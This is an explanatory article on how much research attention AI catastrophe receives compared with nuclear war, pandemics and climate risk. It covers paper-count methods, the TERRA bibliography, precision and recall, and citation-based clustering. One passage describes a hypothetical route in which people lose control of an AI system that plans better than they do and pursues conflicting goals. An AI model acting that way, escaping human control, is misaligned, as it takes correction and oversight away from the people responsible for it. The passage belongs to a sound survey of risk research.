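# How much scholarly and expert attention AI catastrophe receives compared with nuclear war, pandemics and other global risks

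## What is compared, and what counts as attention

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would kill a large share of humanity or do comparable damage worldwide. Lists of these risks usually include nuclear war, pandemics, extreme climate change, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and artificial intelligence (AI). Atomic scientists warned of such dangers soon after the first nuclear weapons, but scholars began to treat them as a single subject only in the 2000s. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) traces the vocabulary to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced "existential risk" in 2002 and then, with Milan Ćirković, edited the 2008 book that popularized "global catastrophic risk".

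*Extinction of the human species*, by the Cambridge researcher Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, quotes a 2023 open letter in which many leading technologists placed extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Several of the papers that Jehn and colleagues reviewed argue instead that the fear of AI is overdone and that biotechnology or nuclear weapons deserve more worry. In disputes like this one, one side tends to claim that hardly anybody studies AI catastrophe, and the other that it takes attention away from older dangers that need it. Anyone can check such claims by counting papers, people, money and expert opinions.

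There is also a practical motive, since somebody has to decide where scarce researchers and budgets go. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, passed by Congress in 2022, requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency to coordinate an assessment of these risks over the next 30 years, as Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues (2024) explain in a report for the research organisation RAND. Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues (2024), in *Accumulating Evidence Using Crowdsourcing and Machine Learning*, hoped, more ambitiously, for a database of all the evidence on how likely and how harmful each risk is, so that governments could deal with the largest ones first. They started with a bibliography because the evidence had to be found before anyone could weigh it.

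### How bad a catastrophe has to be

Existential risk is the narrower idea: the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse without recovery. In the 2022 Act, Congress defined it as only the potential for human extinction (quoted in Pielke 2024, *Global Existential Risks*). In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves argues against equating existential catastrophe with extinction. She reasons that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe must lie in dying out early. Other definitions also include disasters with survivors. Jehn and colleagues, for example, include a long-lasting global dictatorship. A collapse of civilisation that left a few million people alive would therefore count as existential for many researchers, but not under the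 Act.

The disagreement over global catastrophic risk is much wider, and it is about numbers. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge needed a rule for deciding which papers belong in TERRA, its bibliography of the field. The organisers of a 2022 forecasting tournament needed a question precise enough to score. One of them, Ezra Karger, explains their choice in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts about harms over the next five years. In the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), respondents considered both a low and a high threshold in the same sitting.

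| Source | Threshold | Deaths at today's population |
|---|---|---|
| CSER, for TERRA | About 10 million deaths | 10 million |
| 2022 tournament, as told to 80,000 Hours | At least 10% of the world's people die within five years | About 800 million |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths, or more than $100 billion lost, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation | 1 million, or none |
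| Forecasting Research Institute, "major harm event" | At least 50 deaths, or $100 billion in damage | 50, or none |
| Forecasting Research Institute, "global catastrophe" | Over a tenth of humanity dies within a span of five years | About 800 million |
| US law, as quoted by Pielke | Significant harm or setback to human civilisation at the global scale | No figure |

Whether the 1918 influenza counts as a global catastrophe depends on the definition. It killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh, and estimates of the death toll range from 17 million to 100 million. It qualifies under the TERRA rule but not under the tournament's, and a pandemic that killed the same share of people today would also fall short of the tournament's threshold.

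The money thresholds are even looser. In their 2008 book, Bostrom and Ćirković proposed the loss of ten million lives or ten trillion dollars as a threshold for global catastrophe. The 2026 survey by Saeri and colleagues used $100 billion, a hundredth of that sum, so a failure that expensive could count as catastrophic even if it killed nobody. One of the AI surveys pairs the $100 billion threshold with a million deaths, and the other pairs it with fifty. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their more lenient definition makes comparison with the tournament difficult. A probability of "AI catastrophe" is hard to interpret without its threshold.

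### The hazards, and where AI catastrophe begins

A hazard is a particular source of catastrophe. CSER sorts hazards into fifteen categories and concentrates on ten: climate change, ecosystem failure, war or terrorism, AI, biotechnology, other science and technology, the failure of systems such as the electricity grid, natural disease, cosmic disasters and geological ones. These categories don't always match everyday labels. Nuclear war shares "war or terrorism" with chemical and biological weapons. A paper on a natural pandemic goes under "biological disaster", while one on an engineered pandemic could go under biotechnology or war. To compare AI with pandemics, a researcher therefore has to combine papers from several categories.

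The hazards also differ in how they would cause harm. In the worst nuclear scenarios that ÓhÉigeartaigh describes, smoke from burning cities dims the sun for years and harvests fail worldwide, although modelling teams disagree about how much soot would rise. Natural pandemics look very unlikely to kill everyone. Engineered ones cause more worry, because progress in biology keeps reducing the money and skill a small group would need to make a dangerous agent. Climate change could do the most damage if feedbacks push warming beyond the expected range, or if it makes other crises harder to survive.

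ÓhÉigeartaigh describes three routes to an AI catastrophe. People could use AI to wage more destructive wars, or it could help a military crisis to escalate. It could speed up other sciences, such as biology, faster than people learn to govern them. Or people could lose control of a system that plans better than they do and whose goals conflict with theirs. Only loss of control is specific to AI, since the other routes involve war or disease. A pandemic designed with an AI system's help is therefore both an AI risk and a pandemic risk, and anyone comparing the two must decide whether to count it once or twice. Saeri and colleagues had the same problem within AI risk, where help with a bioweapon fits both their category for weapons and cyberattacks and their category for dangerous capabilities.

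An AI catastrophe differs from the ordinary harms of AI mostly in scale, but lists of AI risks group the two together. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review with guidance from more than 100 experts, divides the field into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. Malicious use includes scams and blackmail. In a summary of the report by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, malfunctions include invented facts and flawed code as well as a system that escapes everyone's control. Readers therefore can't tell from a category name whether a paper is about catastrophe.

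A severity scale can separate catastrophe from lesser harms. On the five-point scale that Saeri and colleagues used, a harm was "substantial" if it caused 1 to 99 casualties, "severe" if it caused more than that but no more than a million deaths, and "catastrophic" above that. The scale works less well for harms that aren't measured in deaths. Its top level also includes global democratic collapse, and the researchers concede that this may be far worse than a million deaths. The boundary between catastrophe and lesser harms matters a good deal when counting papers, because some definitions of AI safety research cover only catastrophe, while others include fairness and privacy, which a great many computer scientists work on.

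### Output, effort and concern

"Attention" can mean output (published work), effort (the people and money that go into a problem), or concern (the worry experts express when asked). Any one of these is often a poor stand-in for the others.

Climate science is an enormous field, but Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in 2022 that the most extreme outcomes of climate change, up to global catastrophe or extinction, remain "dangerously unexplored", a phrase ÓhÉigeartaigh quotes. There is more concern about these outcomes than research on them, and a count of all climate papers would not show this gap.

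Asteroids are close to the opposite case, with considerable effort and a low estimated danger. Astronomers have worked out the paths of about 95% of those more than a kilometre across, and on that basis the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of such an impact in the coming century at 1 in 120,000. Astronomers could put a limit on the danger because of this tracking, so the low estimate doesn't show that the effort was misplaced.

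People can also work on a risk without publishing papers about it. Jehn and colleagues found that publications using the terms "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" dipped in 2020, though publications in science as a whole did not. Papers on pandemics increased that year, while those on every other topic decreased or stayed level. They suggest that researchers may have left their usual subjects to work on COVID-19, some of them outside universities, where people may be too busy to write articles. If so, the paper count fell in a year when these researchers were working on a global emergency, and it understates the attention they gave to global risks.

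### How a paper count works

Of the three, output is the easiest to measure. A researcher searches a database of publications for certain words and counts the results. The total depends on the database, the search words and how the results are counted.

The choice of database affects which work is counted. Shackelford and colleagues built TERRA on Scopus, a commercial catalogue, because it was the only one they could search automatically. Scopus lists mainly journal articles and misses many of the books that brought the subject to the public. Jehn and colleagues used OpenAlex, which is similar in scope and free to use. Neither catalogue would include classified government studies of nuclear war.

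The results also depend on the search string, the exact words and connectors that the researcher enters. Jehn and colleagues searched for "global catastrophic risk" OR "existential risk" in titles, abstracts and, where they could, full texts. This finds the labelled literature, meaning publications that use either phrase. They stress that the literature relevant to such risks is far larger. A long study of crop failure after a nuclear war, for example, can contain neither phrase. "Existential risk" also appears in papers on unrelated subjects, such as a patient's illness.

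CSER searched more broadly, using 29 terms that include "human extinction", "end of the world" and "doom". Its researchers built this list by checking their results against an older bibliography of global risks. When their search missed a paper that was in both the bibliography and Scopus, they added a phrase that would find it, unless every candidate phrase was too vague. Words like "doom" also bring in papers unrelated to risk, so people then have to read the abstracts and apply a rule for what to include. CSER's rule includes a paper on the probability of an asteroid strike that could kill everyone, but excludes one on the geological traces of a past strike.

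A search can be judged by its precision, which is the share of the papers it finds that are relevant, and its recall, which is the share of all relevant papers that it finds. CSER's *Machine Learning*, a page about the software that helps to sift papers for TERRA, gives an example. On a generous setting, the software flagged 1,278 papers, of which about 307 were likely to be relevant, so precision was 24%. Recall was 95%. On a strict setting, it flagged 182 papers, of which about 93 were relevant. Precision rose to 51%, but recall fell to 50%.

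These figures are estimates, and they imply two totals that cannot both be right. If 307 papers are 95% of the relevant ones, there are about 320 in all, but if 93 are half, there are only 186. CSER warns that it measured the rates on a test set of papers that people had already labelled, and that the software may do better or worse on new papers.

Uneven precision distorts a comparison between hazards more than low precision does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one search returns 1,000 papers on AI catastrophe and another returns 1,000 on catastrophic pandemics. If four-fifths of the AI papers are relevant but only one-fifth of the pandemic papers are, the searches have found 800 and 200 relevant papers, and the totals are equal only because of how the searches were worded. Uneven recall distorts the comparison in the same way and is harder to detect, because nobody has a complete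 list of relevant papers to check against.

The last choice is which total to measure the papers against. Suppose, again using invented round numbers, that 500 papers on AI catastrophe appear in a year when scientists publish 5 million papers, including 250,000 on AI and 1,000 on global catastrophe of any kind. The 500 papers are then 0.01% of all scientific papers, 0.2% of AI papers and half of the papers on global catastrophe. All three figures are correct, but a writer could quote the first to argue that the subject is neglected or the last to argue that it gets too much attention.

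All of science is the right denominator for asking whether humanity studies its own survival enough, and AI research is the right one for asking whether the people who build AI also study its dangers. Research on catastrophe is the natural denominator for comparing AI with nuclear war and pandemics, but it has every weakness of the search string used to find it. If a hazard's specialists avoid the words "existential" and "catastrophic", their papers are missing from both the hazard's count and the total. Trends also need a denominator, because the number of scientific papers grows almost every year and a topic can gain papers while its share falls.

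## Counting papers by their words

The best-known paper count in this field is in Bostrom's *Existential Risk* (2013), which charts how many papers Scopus listed in August 2012 on dung beetles, snowboarding, zinc oxalate and human extinction. The chart has an axis but no printed totals. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the critical book *Calamity Theory*, puts the bars at 900 papers for dung beetles and fewer than 50 for human extinction. Bostrom called it striking that academics had paid so little attention to existential risk compared with less important topics. A Popular Science reporter, in *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity*, thought the complaint a bit high-handed.

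Bostrom gave several explanations for the gap. Research on extinction spans several disciplines, and the largest risks do not suit the standard methods of any single one. Some of the underlying theory, including population ethics, is unsettled, and people find it hard to think clearly about the end of humanity. He also expected any new money to go mostly to minor risks that are easier to study.

Different versions of the comparison have used different insects. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom wrote that scholars had done more work on the dung fly than on existential risks, but he gave no count. Another version used Coleoptera, the order that includes all beetles, for which Google Scholar returned 245,000 results against fewer than 1,200 for "human extinction". That ratio is about 200 to 1, compared with roughly 20 to 1 in the 2012 chart, and much of the difference must come from counting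 all beetles instead of only dung beetles. Dung beetles may also be unusually popular to study, in which case a comparison with antelopes or sea urchins would have made extinction look less neglected, though a comparison with all of zoology would have made it look far more neglected.

The chart covers only papers on human extinction as a topic, which is a more serious limit for anyone comparing AI with nuclear war. In a note to the 2013 article, Bostrom concedes that a great deal of academic work bears on individual existential risks, and in 2002 he described the literature on the strategy and politics of nuclear war as "vast". His complaint was that hardly anyone studied extinction as such. People who cite the chart to show that scholars ignore a particular hazard are making a claim that he did not make.

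### Changing the search words

In February 2019 a writer on an online forum, who distrusted this kind of evidence, repeated the comparison on Google Scholar. The writer first searched only for work published since 2018, to see whether research on extinction was catching up, and then widened the search in steps.

| Search | Results |
|---|---|
| "Dung beetle" or "dung beetles" | 1,830 |
| "Human extinction" | 449 |
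| "Human extinction", "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" | 940 |
| Those three phrases, plus asteroid detection, supervolcanoes, and gamma ray bursts where the paper also mentioned humans, injury or danger | 1,180 |

A search for beetles returned four times as many results as a search for a single phrase about extinction. Adding two more phrases to the extinction search halved that ratio, and adding a few natural hazards cut it to about one and a half to one. The writer then excluded citations, which are works Google Scholar lists only because they appear in other works' reference lists. The beetle total fell to 1,080 while the longest risk search hardly changed, so global risk came out ahead.

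The writer then read a sample of papers from both searches. The beetle papers were all about dung beetles, but many of the risk papers had nothing to do with risks to humanity. Some were physics papers that matched the search term "gamma ray burst". The writer judged that there would still be more papers on dung beetles after removing the irrelevant ones. This is an impression, since the writer published no count of the irrelevant papers, but it is plausible because "dung beetle" rarely means anything else.

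Two other changes had even larger effects. Shortening "global catastrophic risk" to "catastrophic risk" raised the risk total almost to the number of beetle papers, but insurers use the shorter phrase for hurricanes and droughts. Adding "mass extinction" raised the total above 3,600, more than twice the number of beetle papers, but nearly all the papers with that phrase were about natural history.

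The writer also widened the search on one side only, without adding the Latin names that zoologists often use for dung beetles. Nobody can repeat the count exactly, either. On TERRA's *About* page, CSER's researchers object that search engines' methods are hidden and that different users may get different results.

*Endgame Philosophy*, a critique of Bostrom, repeated his Scopus search in March 2020 and found 2,103 papers on dung beetles and 100 on human extinction. Both totals had more than doubled since his count, but the ratio was still about 20 to 1. A search for "genocide" found 7,166 papers. The critique argues that Bostrom defines existential risk so strictly that he excludes the mass violence people have actually suffered, and then finds little research because his terms are so narrow. It adds that searches for nuclear war, pandemics or engineered bioweapons also find a huge amount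 of work, though Bostrom's note had already acknowledged this about individual hazards. A paper count cannot settle whether genocide belongs with existential risk, because that is a dispute about which events matter.

The critics got a very different result from JSTOR, an archive mainly of work in the humanities and social sciences. There "human extinction" returned 66,809 documents, more than the 43,926 for "genocide". That is half of what JSTOR returned for "extinction" alone, which is implausibly high for an exact phrase, so JSTOR probably matched every document that contained both words, however far apart. "Existential risk" returned only a little over 100 documents, so the critics may have put quotation marks around that phrase but not around "human extinction", which would account for most of the 66,809 documents.

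### Having people read the results

The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA) has volunteers read what its search finds to identify irrelevant papers. Shackelford and colleagues searched Scopus for 29 terms in titles, abstracts and keywords. They also searched reference lists for eight of the terms, so the search could find a paper that cited a work on "human extinction" without using the phrase itself.

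None of the 29 terms names a hazard, so a paper on nuclear winter turns up only if it contains one of the general phrases about doom, catastrophe or survival, or cites a work that does. CSER chose general terms partly to make risks easier to compare and partly because earlier bibliographers had found the literature on single risks such as climate change "too voluminous to catalogue". Its researchers planned a separate search for each hazard, but TERRA's website still lists the bibliographies on AI and on asteroid impacts as yet to be announced.

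Anyone could volunteer to assess papers for CSER, which recruited people through social media, its website and a conference workshop. The volunteers saw titles and abstracts in random order and marked each paper as relevant or irrelevant. CSER invited everyone who assessed at least 500 papers to become a co-author. By the end of August 2018, 51 people had taken part and 19 had reached 500, including eight from CSER.

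To count as relevant, a paper had to deal explicitly with the possibility, probability, impact or management of a global catastrophe. A climate paper qualified only if it was about catastrophic climate change, and a paper on disaster insurance only if it was about loss of life on a global scale. Papers comparing risks also qualified, as did philosophical work on questions such as the value of future lives. Papers about fiction, art or religion did not qualify, an exclusion that matters because the search terms included "apocalypse".

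The search had found 12,635 publications by then, and volunteers had assessed 10,001 of them. At least one volunteer judged 2,313 of those (23%) relevant. Relevant and irrelevant papers appear together on TERRA's *All publications* page, where a paper on whether Covid-19 and diabetes are "fraternal twins" is listed directly above one called "Preventing Nuclear War".

The volunteer readers also disagreed with one another. Two or more people assessed 5,961 of the papers. Of these, 1,722 were accepted as being about global catastrophe by at least one reader, but only 628 by two or more. Average agreement on the 1,722 was 56%, which means that for every reader who accepted a paper, roughly one rejected it. Agreement across all 5,961 papers was 87%, but only because every reader had rejected the other 4,239.

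This disagreement affects the answer to Bostrom. Shackelford and colleagues mention the dung beetle comparison and reply that the literature on existential risk is in fact voluminous. If one acceptance is enough to count a paper, existential risk has 2,313 papers, with a fifth of the database still unread, which is more than the 2,103 dung beetle papers that Scopus listed in March 2020. If a paper needs two acceptances, and the same share of the whole database would get them, existential risk has only about 1,300 papers, fewer than dung beetles. The comparison is rough in any case, because TERRA also searched reference lists and nobody has searched for dung beetle papers that way.

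### Which hazards readers recognised

Volunteers also tagged each relevant paper with the classes of risk it discussed, and Shackelford and colleagues charted the number of papers in each class. Because the search terms name no hazard, the chart shows how many papers on each hazard also use, or cite, the language of global catastrophe. It doesn't rank AI, biotechnology, war or climate change by how much scholars study them. A paper needed only one acceptance to be included, and a paper on several risks could appear in several classes. The researchers drew no ranking from the chart and instead discussed how well readers agreed about each class.

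Biotechnology papers had the highest agreement, at 74%. Papers on AI, climate change, natural disease and cosmic disasters also scored significantly above the 56% average. Papers on war or terrorism, ecosystem failure, geological disasters, system failure and other technologies did not. Readers seem to have recognised papers on AI catastrophe more easily than papers on catastrophic war, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers compared each class with the average and did not test AI against war. A class with few papers can also miss statistical significance even when its readers agree well.

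Shackelford and colleagues suggest that some hazards may be more central to what people mean by existential risk. If so, they warn, the field should take care not to marginalise the others. They add that the distinctive hazards may simply be bigger, or that the pattern may reflect who volunteered, since the readers were not a random sample of researchers in the field.

The size of the risks does not explain the scores well. Cosmic disasters scored above average even though astronomers have largely ruled out an impact by a large asteroid in the coming century, and the class that contains nuclear war did not score above average. A skewed group of volunteers is harder to rule out as an explanation, because eight of the 19 most active readers came from one research centre.

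How CSER defined its classes may also matter. Under its guidance, papers on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, go in the AI class, while papers on lethal autonomous weapons could also go under war. A paper on superintelligence is likely to discuss the fate of humanity. But the abstract of a war paper on deterrence or a chemical attack often doesn't make clear whether the paper concerns a catastrophe with ten million deaths. This could make agreement lower for war papers even if volunteers knew both subjects equally well.

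If readers do agree less about war papers than about AI papers, requiring two readers to accept a paper instead of one would remove a larger share of the war papers. AI would then appear to receive more attention relative to nuclear war, even though nobody had published anything new.

### The same papers, five times the hits

TERRA's software makes the same distinction between relevant and irrelevant papers using a neural network, a program that learns from examples. The network reads the first 200 words of an abstract. Shackelford and colleagues trained it on 80% of the abstracts that volunteers had labelled and tested it on the other 20%. It turns each word into a set of numbers that reflects how the word relates to others, and uses these numbers to calculate the probability that the paper is relevant. The researchers choose how high that probability must be for the software to flag a paper.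 Lowering the threshold raises recall and reduces precision.

In August 2018 they applied three thresholds to the 2,758 papers that nobody had yet read.

| Setting | Precision | Recall | Papers flagged | Probably relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High recall | 24% | 96% | 1,258 | 305 |
| Medium recall | 33% | 75% | 696 | 233 |
| Low recall | 50% | 50% | 243 | 122 |

On the high-recall setting, volunteers could skip more than half of the unread papers and miss about 4% of the relevant ones. On the low-recall setting, they would read 9% of the papers but miss half of the relevant ones. Shackelford and colleagues consider the software good enough to recommend new papers by email, and TERRA has posted monthly updates since June 2019. They are more cautious about using it for systematic reviews, which try to find all the evidence on a question. When they reprinted the article in 2024, they still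 advised using such tools together with bibliographies compiled by hand.

The three settings also show how far raw totals can mislead. The same 2,758 papers produced either 243 hits or 1,258, a fivefold difference that came entirely from the threshold. A simple correction removes most of it:

relevant papers in existence = hits × precision ÷ recall

For the high-recall setting, this gives 1,258 × 0.24 ÷ 0.96, or about 315. The medium setting gives a little over 300 and the low setting about 243. These estimates are much closer together than the hit counts.

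Without such a correction, we can conclude very little from a lead of 1.5 to 1, like the beetles' lead over the widest risk search in 2019. Errors of this size could not explain the 20 to 1 gap on Scopus. The gap is good evidence that few papers use the phrase "human extinction" in the fields that Scopus searches, but weak evidence about how many papers concern events that could cause extinction.

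### From words to hazards

Comparing AI with nuclear war in this way would require a separate search string for each, and estimates of precision and recall for both. Recall is harder to estimate, even for TERRA. CSER checked its general search against an older bibliography that stopped in 2013, so a paper that uses newer vocabulary could be missing without anyone noticing. This is a particular worry for AI, where much of the technical language is recent.

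Few researchers have done this work for even one hazard, so published word counts are more useful for following a vocabulary over time than for ranking hazards. Even for that purpose, someone has to keep checking the search results. Shackelford and colleagues found that the number of papers matching their search each year grew rapidly between 1978 and 2017. They call the growth exponential, but they fitted a quadratic curve, which rises more slowly in the long run. The curve gives a few dozen papers at most for 1978 and about 600 for 2017.

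The share of papers that volunteers judged relevant fell over the same period. Research on global catastrophe therefore grew more slowly than the unscreened total, which included more and more papers that used words like "doom" or "existential threat" but were about something else. Grouping papers by the works they cite can reduce the dependence on wording. Jehn and colleagues did this in 2025, although they still used a word search to find the papers they started with.

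## Mapping the field by shared references

Two papers on the same subject tend to cite some of the same earlier work, even if they describe the subject in different words. Bibliographic coupling therefore treats papers as similar when their reference lists overlap. Applying it to thousands of papers produces a network that software can sort into groups without anyone naming the subjects in advance. Jehn and colleagues did this for the labelled literature in July 2025, in the first systematic review of its kind.

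### From 3,437 documents to 1,105

On 3 July 2024 the researchers searched OpenAlex for "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" and got 3,437 documents. They expected "global catastrophic risk" to be reliable, because hardly anyone used it before 2008 and few people outside the field use it now. They expected "existential risk" to bring in unrelated papers, which they planned to remove.

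They then linked the documents using fractional counting, which gives a reference less weight the more often the documents in the dataset cite it:

strength of a link = sum, over all shared references, of 1 ÷ (number of documents citing that reference)

Suppose the dataset has only three papers, A, B and C. All three cite Bostrom's 2002 article, but only A and B cite a technical report on AI. Bostrom's article has three citations, so it adds 1/3 to the link between each pair of papers. The report has two, so it adds 1/2 to the link between A and B. That link has a strength of 5/6, compared with 1/3 for each of the links to C.

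The rule makes little difference in this small dataset, since a plain count of shared references would also put A and B closest together, but it matters a great deal in a large one. If 300 documents cite Bostrom's article, the article adds only 1/300 to each link, and A and B are then about 150 times as closely linked to each other as either is to C. Many papers in this field cite the same few works for their definitions, so a plain count would make unrelated papers look alike.

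The researchers used the program VOSviewer, with its default settings, to sort the network into clusters, which are groups of documents more strongly linked to one another than they would be in a random network. They dropped documents that shared few or no references with the main network, as well as clusters of five or fewer documents.

Each of the nine researchers looked through the titles and abstracts in every cluster and wrote a short description of it before they compared notes and agreed on names. They excluded eight clusters that most of them thought had nothing to do with global catastrophe, then three small ones after a closer reading found very few relevant papers. That left 1,105 documents, about a third of what the search had found.

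One of the two anonymous referees who commented publicly on the preprint by Jehn and colleagues noted how much depends on these judgements, and thought another team would be unlikely to get exactly the same results. The referee still considered the method solid and clearly described. All nine researchers had experience in the field. Five worked at CSER or at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after a catastrophe, so they were partly mapping their own institutes' work.

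The screening was also coarser than TERRA's, where volunteers judged papers one at a time. Accepting or rejecting whole clusters can keep irrelevant papers that are grouped with relevant ones and discard relevant papers that are grouped with irrelevant ones.

### Ten clusters

| Cluster | What its papers discuss |
|---|---|
| Foundations | Definitions, ways to estimate rare risks, duties to future generations, space settlement |
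| Artificial intelligence | Extinction risk from advanced AI, nearer-term harms, the moral status of digital minds |
| Climate change | Routes from warming to catastrophe, security, the dangers of solar geoengineering |
| Governance | Mostly geoengineering, with some work on treaties and institutions |
| Pandemics | COVID-19, earlier outbreaks, how the public sees risk, diseases that spread from animals |
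| Transhumanism | Using technology to change human beings, for example to make them more moral |
| Global resilience and food security | Food supplies after an eruption, a nuclear war or the loss of the electricity grid |
| Risk management and mitigation | Crises that set off other crises, supply chains, rules for new technology |
| Reasoning and risk | Biases in how people judge risk, often with AI as the example |
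| Emerging biotechnologies, emerging futures | Synthetic biology, its possible misuse and its long-term effects |

AI has the most papers of any hazard, with climate change a close second. Jehn and colleagues estimate that AI accounts for about a quarter of the publications in a typical year. That would be around 40 papers in 2023, which is few for a subject that gets so much public attention.

Most of the AI cluster concerns existential risk, and most of its papers focus on extinction in particular. The cluster also includes many papers that aren't about catastrophe. Some deal with mistakes by AI systems in government offices, or with whether an AI system could be a legal person. Others describe the benefits of AI.

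The other clusters have the same problem, and some have it worse. Most of the pandemic papers use "existential risk" loosely to mean that disease is dangerous. One is a history of face masks that begins with the Manchurian plague of 1910–11, and another is about fake news during COVID-19. In the climate cluster, only two papers discuss what an existential risk from climate change would be. One sets temperature thresholds, classing warming above 3 °C as catastrophic and above 5 °C as something worse. The other includes threats to the survival of a single community or even a single person. Removing every paper that does not concern a worldwide catastrophe would probably raise the ratio of AI papers to pandemic papers.

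Papers on biological risks, unlike those on AI, are scattered across several clusters. The article that introduced the term "global catastrophic biological risk" is in the foundations cluster. Work on engineered organisms has its own cluster, although its papers seldom explicitly connect the subject to global catastrophe, and a few papers on biological danger are in the transhumanism cluster. Comparing the AI cluster with the pandemic cluster alone therefore understates the attention that biological risks receive.

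Nearly all the other clusters also include papers that discuss AI. In the cluster on reasoning and risk, most of the papers that address a specific hazard are about AI or other technologies. One paper in the governance cluster proposes a Universal Global Peace Treaty, partly to reduce the risk that somebody would use a superintelligent AI in war. These papers don't count toward the AI total because the software puts each paper in only one cluster.

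AI's narrow lead over climate change does not mean much, because so many errors bias the results in different directions. The finding that AI is one of the two main hazards in this literature is more reliable, because it would hold even without a good many of the papers.

### Growth since 2010

The labelled literature grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, or about 23% a year on average. These totals still include some irrelevant papers, but Jehn and colleagues found a similar trend in TERRA's data, where volunteers had confirmed that the papers were relevant.

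The foundations and governance clusters dominated the first decade of the century. Since then the papers have been spread more evenly and the clusters' shares have changed fairly little, though governance has shrunk steadily. The food security cluster grew out of two papers published in 2015. The number of AI papers has risen mainly because the whole field has grown. The researchers write that the emphasis on AI has "intensified over time", which is hard to reconcile with steady shares unless they mean the years before 2010 or the discussion of AI in other clusters.

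Jehn and colleagues attribute the 2020 dip to researchers switching to COVID-19. As evidence, they point to the life sciences, where papers on the disease increased rapidly that year and papers on everything else declined.

Because the pandemic papers are loosely worded, part of their increase in 2020 could have another explanation. Some authors may have been newcomers to research on global catastrophe who used "existential risk" to describe COVID-19. Both explanations could be true, and checking what each 2020 author had published earlier would help to separate them.

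### AI and the founding texts

The foundations cluster shares more references with the AI and climate clusters than with any others. Jehn and colleagues attribute the overlap with AI to the interests of early scholars. In their first draft, they named Bostrom and Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, as people who considered AI a serious threat. In the revised text, they drop the names and describe many early scholars as particularly interested in advanced AI.

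Neither version explains why climate change also overlaps with the founding texts. Part of the reason may be that AI and climate change have the most papers of any hazards in the dataset. The researchers measured overlap by adding up the links between all the papers in two clusters, so a cluster with more papers will tend to have a larger total even if its papers are individually no closer to the founding texts.

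The food security cluster also shares many references with the foundations, and the researchers say the founding works directly inspired it. The remaining clusters overlap most with clusters other than the foundations. Their papers often bring up global catastrophe as a discussion point but are mainly about something else.

The preprint by Jehn and colleagues traced the focus on AI to the field's origins. Its second referee called this potentially misleading, because the field's history goes back to fears of nuclear weapons. Bostrom's 2002 article had one paragraph on AI, and the 2008 book had one chapter on it and much more on nuclear and natural risks. The referee thought researchers turned to AI later, after studying it more, and were very unlikely to turn away again.

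In the final version, the researchers acknowledge the nuclear origins and agree that the 2002 article mentioned AI only in passing. They still argue that much of the early work under the new labels gave AI major attention.

AI's share of the papers would be poor evidence of how serious the danger is if the focus on AI came from the interests of a few founders, and somewhat better evidence, though still indirect, if it developed as researchers compared the hazards. Overlapping references cannot show which account is right, since later authors would cite the founding texts in either case.

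### Why nuclear war has no cluster

Nuclear war does not form its own cluster, although it appears on most of the lists of hazards that Jehn and colleagues reviewed. They call the lack of focus on it "especially striking". By contrast, a 2020 study by Boyd and Wilson, which the review cites, found that 69% of the mentions of existential hazards in the United Nations digital library concerned nuclear war.

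The likely reason is that nuclear war already had its own literature. Scholars have studied it as a distinct subject since 1945, more than half a century before anyone wrote of "existential risk" in this sense. They have their own vocabulary and did not need to cite Bostrom to explain why the subject matters, so most of their work either did not appear in the search or shares too few references with the other papers to connect to them.

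Researchers inside the field leave out the labels too. Jehn led a 2024 paper on growing seaweed as food after a nuclear war that uses neither label, so his own review did not include it. He and his colleagues suspect this is common in technical work, where authors see no reason to repeat the general argument about catastrophe in every paper.

A few papers on nuclear war did connect to the network. In one, Scouras argues that the combined effects of blast, damage to infrastructure and a colder climate clearly make nuclear war a global catastrophic risk, but that the size of those effects is very uncertain. In another, Pearce and Denkenberger estimate that no country needs more than 100 nuclear weapons for deterrence. Papers in the food security cluster also mention nuclear war, but mostly as a reason to study emergency food, which is their main subject. The search found nothing that explicitly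 examines conflict between great powers as a global catastrophic risk.

Age cannot be the whole explanation, because scientists have studied human-caused climate change for about as long as nuclear war, and climate change has a large cluster. Jehn and colleagues point out this puzzle without resolving it, but they say the climate cluster consists mainly of global risk researchers writing about the climate, with far fewer climate scientists writing about global catastrophe. If so, most climate science is missing from the map too, and climate change has a large cluster because global risk researchers took it up themselves, while mostly leaving nuclear war to others. The loose use of "existential" in climate papers may also have enlarged the cluster.

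Two other established subjects, ecosystem collapse and asteroid and comet impacts, are also missing. Ecosystem collapse has a large research community that is older than the labels, and the researchers explain its absence the same way they explain that of nuclear war. They suggest that impacts are missing because one is unlikely soon and its effects would resemble those of a huge eruption or a nuclear winter, which other papers already cover. They conclude that hazards that became prominent in the past two decades, as AI did, are more likely to be connected with this literature.

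The missing cluster therefore shows that few of the people who study global catastrophe as a subject in itself write mainly about nuclear war. Many more of them write about AI. They are a small group, so the missing cluster is not evidence that scholars in general ignore nuclear war.

### Who writes the papers

About 60% of the publications come from authors in the United States and the United Kingdom. Germany, Australia and Canada also contribute a fair number, and very few authors work outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Software that guesses gender from first names classifies about three-quarters of the authors as men, and the ten most prolific are all men.

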